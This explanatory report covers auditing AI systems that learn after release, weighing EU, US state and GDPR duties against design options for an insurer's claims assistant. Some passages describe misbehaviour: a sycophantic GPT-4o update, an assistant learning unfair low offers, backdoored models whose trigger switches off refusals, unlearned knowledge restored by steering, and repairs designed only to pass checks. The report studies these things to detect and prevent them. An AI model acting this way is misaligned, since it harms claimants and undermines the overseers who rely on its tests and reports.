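Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. Their technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, the Commission must publish guidance with a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the requirements start to apply to health insurance pricing.

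A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu describes monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Unlike a test report, which describes one version, monitoring follows the system through its updates, so it can show how the system behaves now, at least on average, and roughly when its behaviour changed.

The insurer can date a change more precisely when it has more data. Suppose the pricing assistant quotes for 100 self-employed customers a day, and their premiums vary by about £200 for reasons the insurer's analysis cannot explain. The standard error of one day's average is 200/√100, or £20. If an update raises premiums by £20, the increase is no larger than ordinary daily variation. Over 30 days, the standard error falls to about £3.70. The insurer can then see the increase clearly, but the monthly average combines 30 versions of the assistant, so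 the data may not show which night's training caused it.

Article 72 also leaves much of the design to the provider. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and the data may come from the organisations using the system or from other sources. The insurer can monitor every quote and still miss the problem if nobody records which customers are self-employed.

### When does a modified model get a new provider?

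The pricing assistant is based on a general-purpose model, for which the AI Act has separate rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its main pre-training run, whatever changes the original developer makes before or after release. An update therefore does not free the developer from its duties. It must keep its documentation current and, for models with systemic risk, continuously assess and reduce that risk. But if the developer keeps only the latest version of the documentation, it does not help an auditor who needs to know about last March.

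Another company that modifies the model, such as the insurer, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know the original model's training computation and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

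Few companies will come close to the threshold. Suppose the base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and each of the insurer's nightly updates uses 250 million. If the model's size stays the same, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens, or 20,000 updates. Even if the insurer had to add its updates together, it would take nearly 55 years to reach the threshold.

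Qi and colleagues' experiments on refusals showed that behaviour can change well before a modification reaches the compute threshold. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience with companies to make a similar criticism. They warn that the threshold may miss modifications that use little computation but substantially alter a model's risks, and that modifiers may struggle to estimate the computation without the original developer's help.

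The Commission can reply that the threshold is only an indication and that the test is whether the change is significant. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reads the guidelines this way, with the degree of change assessed case by case. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the threshold more firmly, stating that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed it. Neither document is binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

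A company that does become the provider has to document only its own modification, including the new training data, which would help an auditor trace the model's lineage. A company below the threshold has no such duty under the rules for general-purpose models, but the insurer would still have to document its pricing assistant as a high-risk system. The claims assistant is probably not high-risk, so neither set of rules would require a record of its training on A, B or C.

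### Reports and audits for frontier models

US states have focused on frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, that summer. Its disclosure duties also start on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a safety framework or undergo audits until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

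Both states require a transparency report whenever a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The report must also state the release date, the languages and types of media the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that developers may include this information in a system card, the document many already publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks.

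A system card is useful evidence of what a model was like at release, and an outside evaluation is useful evidence of the version the evaluators received. Whether either still applies after an update depends largely on what counts as a substantial modification. The Illinois law does not define this, according to Crowell. New York requires developers to address the question in their own safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer that sets a high threshold could release many small updates without a new report.

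OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows how much a model could change between reports. The model kept its name, and a developer could reasonably argue that such an update is not a substantial modification under these laws. Even if it counted as one, a summary of catastrophic risks would probably not mention sycophancy.

The Illinois audit covers the company more than the model. The auditor's report assesses the developer's "internal controls", including whether it has appointed senior staff and given them enough authority to implement its safety framework (DLA Piper, 2026). The law does not define internal controls further. The developer may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It then sends the redacted report to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency, and publishes it with a summary.

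Such an audit can remain relevant as the model changes, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its software. For example, an auditor might find that nobody has the authority to stop a risky update. But the audit doesn't answer any of the four questions about a particular version, and a company with excellent controls can still release a harmful update that its tests miss. The other two states, California and New York, rely on disclosure alone. Cooley (2026) reported in July that neither state's frontier law requires an independent audit of compliance.

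### What does a deletion record prove?

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have their personal data erased. If an insurer has a patient's letter in a folder, it can delete the letter and show a record of the deletion. It is harder to remove the letter's influence from a model trained on it and to show that this has been done.

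The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed personal data in AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, part of the engineers' training text *Fundamentals of Secure AI Systems with Personal Data*, draws two main points from the Board's work. The first is that a model may itself be subject to data protection rules unless its operator can demonstrate that nobody can extract personal data from it. The second is that operators should consider techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data after training, despite the technical difficulties.

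The words "remove or suppress" cover two different results. An output filter that stops the assistant from repeating the patient's diagnosis may be enough to protect her from exposure, even though the weights still depend on her letter. If the legal concern is whether someone can extract the data, an operator might satisfy it without showing that the data's influence is gone. The duty would not cover the low offers either way, because a tendency to offer people less is not anyone's personal data.

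The training text sets no test for unlearning methods and cites no case in which an authority accepted unlearning as compliance. An operator that unlearns instead of retraining therefore has to choose its own evidence, and a regulator may disagree.

When a system is retired, the text mainly advises recording which data the operator deleted, including backups and input logs, when it was deleted, and on whose authority. These records can support a claim that the files are gone. The text also recommends protecting the model as carefully as the data unless a check shows that it could not reveal personal data. An insurer that keeps old checkpoints for auditors would have to check or protect them in the same way, which adds to the conflict between deletion and replay.

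A regulator can avoid judging an unlearning method by ordering the company to delete the whole model, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done in several cases. Deletion is easier to verify, but it may not remove everything the model passed on. Suppose a regulator ordered the insurer to delete S_1, the claims assistant that had trained on the doctors' letters. The drafts S_1 wrote would still be in the files for B, and S_2 would still have started from S_1's weights. An effective order would have to cover later versions and the data the model generated, and the regulator would need the insurer's lineage records to identify them.

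### Who is responsible for what a system learns?

Data protection law starts from an identifiable company that controls the data, but responsibility for a learned behaviour is harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the retrained model for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it discriminates illegally against clients.

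The agent caused the change but may have been unable to notice it, while the developer, who understands such risks far better, did not cause this one. Wilf-Townsend argues that the law can easily hold AI laboratories responsible today because they have both knowledge and control. If models learned from use, some control would pass to users who know much less, and developers would be harder to hold liable for the results. He adds that this would also weaken rules aimed at companies' conduct, such as the Illinois audit, if the important changes happened after the company's work was done.

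One answer is that people who teach a system by using it have only limited control over it. In the update S_t = U_t(S_{t−1}, D_t, r_t), the insurance agent supplies part of the data D_t, while the company that designed the learning process chooses the rule U_t. The company decides what counts as a reward, how much each update can change the system, which tests can block a release and whether anyone can reverse it. When Composer learned to put off risky edits, users had supplied the data, but Cursor had written the reward, and its engineers corrected it. A company that lets a product learn from insurance agents can foresee that some will teach it bad habits. Article 15(4) similarly makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for feedback loops.

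This answer is convincing as long as the company runs the learning process on its own machines. It is weaker if customers run the model themselves and choose how to train it, because the developer may never see the data or the resulting version. Existing rules make some allowance for this. Under the Commission's guidelines, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who modified a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the terms on which New York's governor signed the law. Those terms would let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unrelated company had modified. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk.

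Whichever rule applies, a court would need to know what each party contributed, and the records may be split among the developer, which has the original training data, the software company, which has the update rule, and the agent's office, which has the conversations. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual users' versions, but warns that this could intrude on users' privacy. He also stresses that his argument is speculative, since learning in use may prove harmless or never arrive in general-purpose models. The division of records is already a practical issue for narrower products such as Cursor's.

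### The duties compared

| Duty | Evidence it produces | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs (AI Act, Article 12) | Inputs, outputs, times and usually the version | What is it now? | What the version learned and how it treats other cases |
| Technical documentation (Annex IV) | Versions, descriptions of training data, test reports and relevant changes | What changed? | That the record is complete and the described training produced the released version |
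| Control of feedback loops (Article 15(4)) | A description of the safeguards and any tests of them | Why did it change? | That the safeguards still work after many rounds of learning |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Performance over time | What is it now? | Which update caused a shift |
| Rules for modified general-purpose models | Documentation of large modifications | What changed? | The effects of modifications below the threshold |
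| Transparency reports (New York and Illinois) | Risk assessments at release | What is it now? | Behaviour after updates that the developer considers minor |
| Independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | A redacted report on internal controls | None directly | How any particular version behaves |
| Erasure of personal data (GDPR, Article 17) | A record of the deleted files | Is the removed thing gone? | That the weights no longer depend on the data |
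| Order to delete a model | A record of the deleted model | Is the removed thing gone? | That no copies remain and no later model learned from it |

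## Which designs make a changing system easier to audit?

Much remains unproved even when the insurer meets its legal duties, partly because of how it built the claims assistant. Everything the assistant learns goes into the same weights, so an auditor cannot take out A to see what difference it made, and the insurer cannot remove A without disturbing B. Other designs keep the lessons separate, or limit how fast and how far the system can change. These designs make some of the auditor's questions much easier to answer, but the system usually performs somewhat worse.

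### Updates in batches, with a way back

The insurer could collect a week's corrections, train a candidate version on them, and release it only if it compares well with the version in use. Suppose both versions draft offers for the same 2,000 claims, and the offers differ noticeably on 60. At two minutes per draft, staff can review those 60 in two hours, whereas all 2,000 would take 67 hours. By reviewing only the 60, they would miss any unfair offer that both versions make.

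Ferrario and Hatherley point to "update compatibility", which means restricting updates so that behaviour stays the same where users rely on it. A simple measure is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For example, an old version might be right on 900 of 1,000 insurance claims and a new one on 920, but the new one might get 45 of the original 900 wrong. Accuracy has then risen, but compatibility is only 95%, so an insurer that requires 98% compatibility would have to reject the update.

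If a released version misbehaves, the insurer can go back to the previous one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This requires the whole earlier system state, including prompts, filters and memory. In a system that also unlearns, going back can undo a deletion. If training on C goes wrong, the insurer can safely return to S_3, but returning to S_2 would restore everything the assistant learned from the doctors' letters. Each stored version therefore needs a list of the deletions that came after it. The insurer also has to set aside the drafts and corrections it collected while the faulty version was running, or they will end up in the training data for the next update.

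### Modules that come out whole

An insurer that expects to remove material can give each training episode its own module. Suppose that in the one-number model the base is 0 and the modules' values add up. If the insurer trains A's module first and then B's on top of it, A's module is +2 and B's is +3, because B starts from 2. Removing A leaves 3, but an assistant trained only on B would be at 4. If the insurer instead trains B's module on the unchanged base, that module is +4, and removing A leaves 4. The drawback is that the modules weren't trained to work together, so combined they give 6, where ordinary training gives 5.

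Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a language model on this principle.

1. They trained a public model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. For each of seven further datasets, which stood in for private collections, they copied part of every layer and trained the copy, called an expert, on that dataset alone. The public model stayed frozen beside it, so that each expert learned to work with the same partner.
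3. Each expert also learned its own row of the router, the component that decides which experts handle a given token.
4. They put the experts side by side and stacked the rows, without any joint training.

For an input *x*, a layer then computes

y = sum over the selected experts of (router's weight for expert *i*) · M_i(x)

To withdraw a dataset, the operator deletes its expert M_i and the matching row. No other weights have learned from that data. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on other tasks.

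FlexOlmo's eight-part model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of training computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the data apart therefore reduces accuracy somewhat if computation is plentiful. It also increases the computation needed per answer, which was 2.5 times that of an ordinary model for a version with three experts.

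Removing a module doesn't remove all of its influence if other parts have trained with it in place. The best FlexOlmo scores come from an optional last step that adjusts all the router's rows together. This step uses only public text, but a classifier picks that text for its resemblance to the private data. If a hospital later withdraws its expert, the remaining rows still reflect having been trained with it. The trace is small because the rows hold only about a million of the model's 37 billion parameters. Skipping the step lowers the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3, so an operator that expects deletion requests can reasonably skip it. Training the whole model jointly after merging would leave a much larger trace.

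A module in use can also leak its training data. Shi and colleagues recovered 0.7% of a sample of 10,000 mathematical documents from the merged model and 1.6% from the mathematics expert alone, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had not been trained on them. An operator that withdraws a module must also destroy its stored copies.

The insurer could similarly train one LoRA adapter per episode, each on the unchanged S_0. The adapters would be smaller than SISA's separate models and, unlike UnCLe, would leave no shared weights that every task has changed. The auditor could switch off A's adapter and check whether the offer for the flooded kitchen changes. Since B and C never trained with A in place, this test would give the same result as retraining without A on the recorded data, with no need to retrain.

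To keep A's influence out of the corrections in B, the insurer also has to switch A's adapter off while the assistant drafts for B. The drafts will be worse, so staff will have more to correct.

### Notes instead of new weights

The insurer could also keep all the weights fixed and let the assistant write notes, which software retrieves for later claims. An auditor can read the notes. If the decision log lists the notes the assistant was given, the auditor can also rerun a draft without one of them, using the same random choices, and see whether the offer rises. This test provides causal attribution for a single decision and requires generating only one extra answer.

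Deleting a note is easy, but later notes may depend on it. Suppose the assistant records that claimants without a lawyer usually accept 60% of the estimate. Weeks later, it reads that note and writes a second one advising low opening offers on small water claims. Deleting the first note doesn't remove the second.

These descendants multiply quickly. Suppose the store holds 1,000 notes, one of them unwanted, and the assistant reads five random notes each time it writes a new one. If *T* of the store's *N* notes are affected, each new note has a chance of about 5*T*/*N* of drawing on the unwanted material, so *T* grows on average with the fifth power of *N*. When the store reaches 2,000 notes, the original note has about 31 descendants.

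The insurer can find a note's descendants if every note carries a list of the notes that the assistant read while writing it. It can then delete the descendants or have the assistant rewrite them, which is far quicker than retraining. Some deletions will be unnecessary, because the assistant may have read a note without being influenced by it. Rewriting also does not change what staff and claimants said in reply to the earlier drafts. The design adds a modest amount of computation to every claim for as long as the system runs, because the model has to read the retrieved notes as well as the claim.

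### How far may the system drift?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a deployed model within a measurable distance of the state that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it automatically if it drifts too far. It adds that no mature theory of such limits exists. How well a limit works depends heavily on the choice of distance.

The distance between the old and new weights is easy to calculate, but it is a poor measure of how much the system's behaviour has changed. Suppose a model calculates an offer in pounds as 100 times one weight plus a second weight. Raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the offer by £10, while raising the second by 1 raises it by only £1.

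A more natural choice is to compare the two versions' predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence does this for each token:

KL = sum over possible tokens of p · ln(p/q)

Here *p* is the old version's probability for a token and *q* is the new version's. Suppose a letter to a claimant has 300 tokens, and an update changes only the token that states the offer. The probability of a fair offer falls from 90% to 10%, and the probability of a low offer rises from 10% to 90%. The divergence at that token is 0.8 · ln 9, or about 1.76, which averages 0.006 per token over the whole letter. Now suppose a different update only makes the tone friendlier, shifting an even choice between two words to 60:40 at every token. The average is then 0.020 per token, more than three times as much. A limit on average divergence that permits the friendlier tone would therefore also permit the low offers.

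This also happens in practice. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most, and the differences were mainly in formatting.

For the insurer, the best distance measure is the change in the harm itself, which is the gap between offers to claimants with and without lawyers. A general measure such as the KL divergence is still useful as a second trigger, to catch changes that nobody thought to specify. The legal value of a drift limit is uncertain because, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the European Commission has not yet addressed whether unpredictable drift within fixed bounds counts as a "foreseen" change under the AI Act.

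### Comparing two versions without knowing what to look for

Model diffing searches for systematic differences between two versions of a model, including ones that no test covers. Some methods compare only the models' answers, so outsiders can use them. Kempf and colleagues gave pairs of models 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A language model described how the two answers to each prompt differed, and software grouped these descriptions into general claims. An AI judge then checked the claims on 500 other prompts.

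The method found undocumented changes between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as a rise in the share of answers containing tables from 0.7% to 13.9%. It also recognised a model that the researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The claim that this model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the answers. The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption hardly ever surfaced in those conversations, so the method reported side effects of the training instead, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues warn against relying on such methods alone for an audit.

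Other methods compare the internals. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the old weights from the new ones, layer by layer, and break the difference into directions:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The update can change a layer's output most along the directions u_i with the largest σ_i. The method keeps 40 of these directions per layer and records how closely the model's activations align with each on ordinary inputs. It then flags any input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

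In nine set-ups using models with a backdoor (a secret trigger that switches off their refusals), the method caught 93% to 100% of triggered inputs and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Results varied more on three unlearned models, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about the removed topic. Steering along these directions also partly restored hazardous knowledge in a model unlearned with RMU, which is direct evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed.

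The method suits rare triggers better than common behaviors. If a fifth of all claimants have no lawyer, the activations behind the low offers will not look unusual. The auditor would instead have to work out what the directions mean. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for several public models and found that training had included, for example, emoji and prompts for an image generator.

Crosscoders make that interpretation easier by learning one shared dictionary of internal features for both versions, so an auditor can look for features that only the new version uses. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that the standard training method can wrongly mark a feature as new. Earlier crosscoders also worked poorly when fine-tuning had made only a narrow change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports an improved crosscoder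 that found the features responsible for the altered behaviour in ten test models, including cases of emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. These models had between one and nine billion parameters, and the researchers knew what had changed in each, whereas an auditor of the claims assistant would not.

### Is the refusal mechanism still there?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that once researchers know which internal features make a model refuse dangerous requests, they check after every update whether those features are still present. Checking perhaps 50 features would be quicker than testing the model on a very large number of prompts, and it might reveal that a mechanism is weakening before the model's behaviour changes. The initiative acknowledges that the tools for this do not exist yet. Current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers have no mature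 way to follow a feature through millions of updates.

Even with better tools, a monitor has to follow the whole path from detecting a harmful request to refusing it, because the speech models that stopped refusing after harmless training could still detect harmful requests.

The initiative also suggests separating stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from plastic ones, which learn. But a frozen safety component takes input from the parts that change, so it may no longer detect a dangerous request if an update alters how the assistant represents that request.

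### Audits that run by themselves

Continuous auditing automates the checks and repeats them for as long as the system is in use. The European standards body ETSI published a specification for this in January 2026, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*, or CABCA. A company first turns each legal requirement into a number with a threshold, a measuring method and a schedule. Software takes the measurements at set intervals and whenever the company deploys a new model, then updates the system's status.

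One of the specification's two invented examples is a customer support assistant that must not reveal personal data. It passes because the software measures leaks in 0.3% of outputs, below the limit of 0.5%. The example gives no sample size, although ETSI requires companies to identify sources of uncertainty. With three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 0.78% at 95% confidence, so the pass would be weak evidence that the system meets the limit. With 15 leaks in 5,000 outputs, the upper bound would be 0.46%, which is within the limit.

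The other example measures drift in a sales-forecasting program by comparing incoming data with the original training data. For an assistant that learns, this would miss the main risk, because an update that halved every offer would not change the incoming claims.

No published study appears to have tested CABCA on a system that learns in use. Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a program that answers questions about medical images, using parts of an industry questionnaire. Knoblauch and Großmann (2026), in *Automating Lifecycle Compliance*, describe a version that produces a "continuously valid declaration of conformity", an ambitious claim given how little the method has been tested. *ARC-2* (2026) proposes a related scheme for autonomous robots, with triggers for reassessment and a procedure for making changes safely.

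*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes that every compliance claim should state a confidence level and an expiry date, and it counts any configuration change as a substantial modification. This makes the limits of a pass explicit, but if the configuration includes the weights, an assistant that learns every night would need a new claim every day.

Automating the repairs as well complicates auditing. In Marino and Lane's blueprint, an "Inspector" program looks for violations and a "Mechanic" program fixes them, for instance by fine-tuning or unlearning, until the Inspector finds no more. Each repair is an update that somebody has to log. An outside auditor would also need checks that the Mechanic's repairs were not designed to pass.

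### Rebuilding the claims assistant

The table shows how far each design would answer the auditor's four questions.

| Design | What is it now? | What changed? | Why did it change? | Is the removed thing gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches with rollback | Yes, for what the tests cover | Yes, answer by answer | Only down to the batch | No, and going back may restore it |
| Removable modules | Only with tests | Yes, which modules came and went | Yes, by switching one off | Yes, if nothing else trained with the module or on its outputs |
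| Stored notes | Partly, since the notes are readable | Yes, note by note | Yes, for single decisions | Only if the insurer traces later notes |
| Drift limits | Roughly, on the chosen measure | How far, but not what | No | No |
| Model diffing | No | Leads worth testing | Sometimes a hint | It can expose suppression |
| Monitoring of refusal | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | No | No |
| Continuous auditing | Yes, for the chosen measures | When a measure moved | No | Only with a test for it |

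For the insurer, the most useful combination is weekly batches and one adapter per episode. The insurer would train every adapter on the unchanged S_0, produce the drafts for each episode with the other adapters off, and block any release that widens the gap in offers by more than a set amount. When the woman with the flooded kitchen complains, the auditor could look up the version, switch off one adapter at a time and compare the offers within an afternoon, instead of doing 40 training runs over ten days. If the offer stays low with every adapter off, the cause is in the base model or its prompts. The auditor can test the prompts by changing them, but can't switch off any part of the base model.
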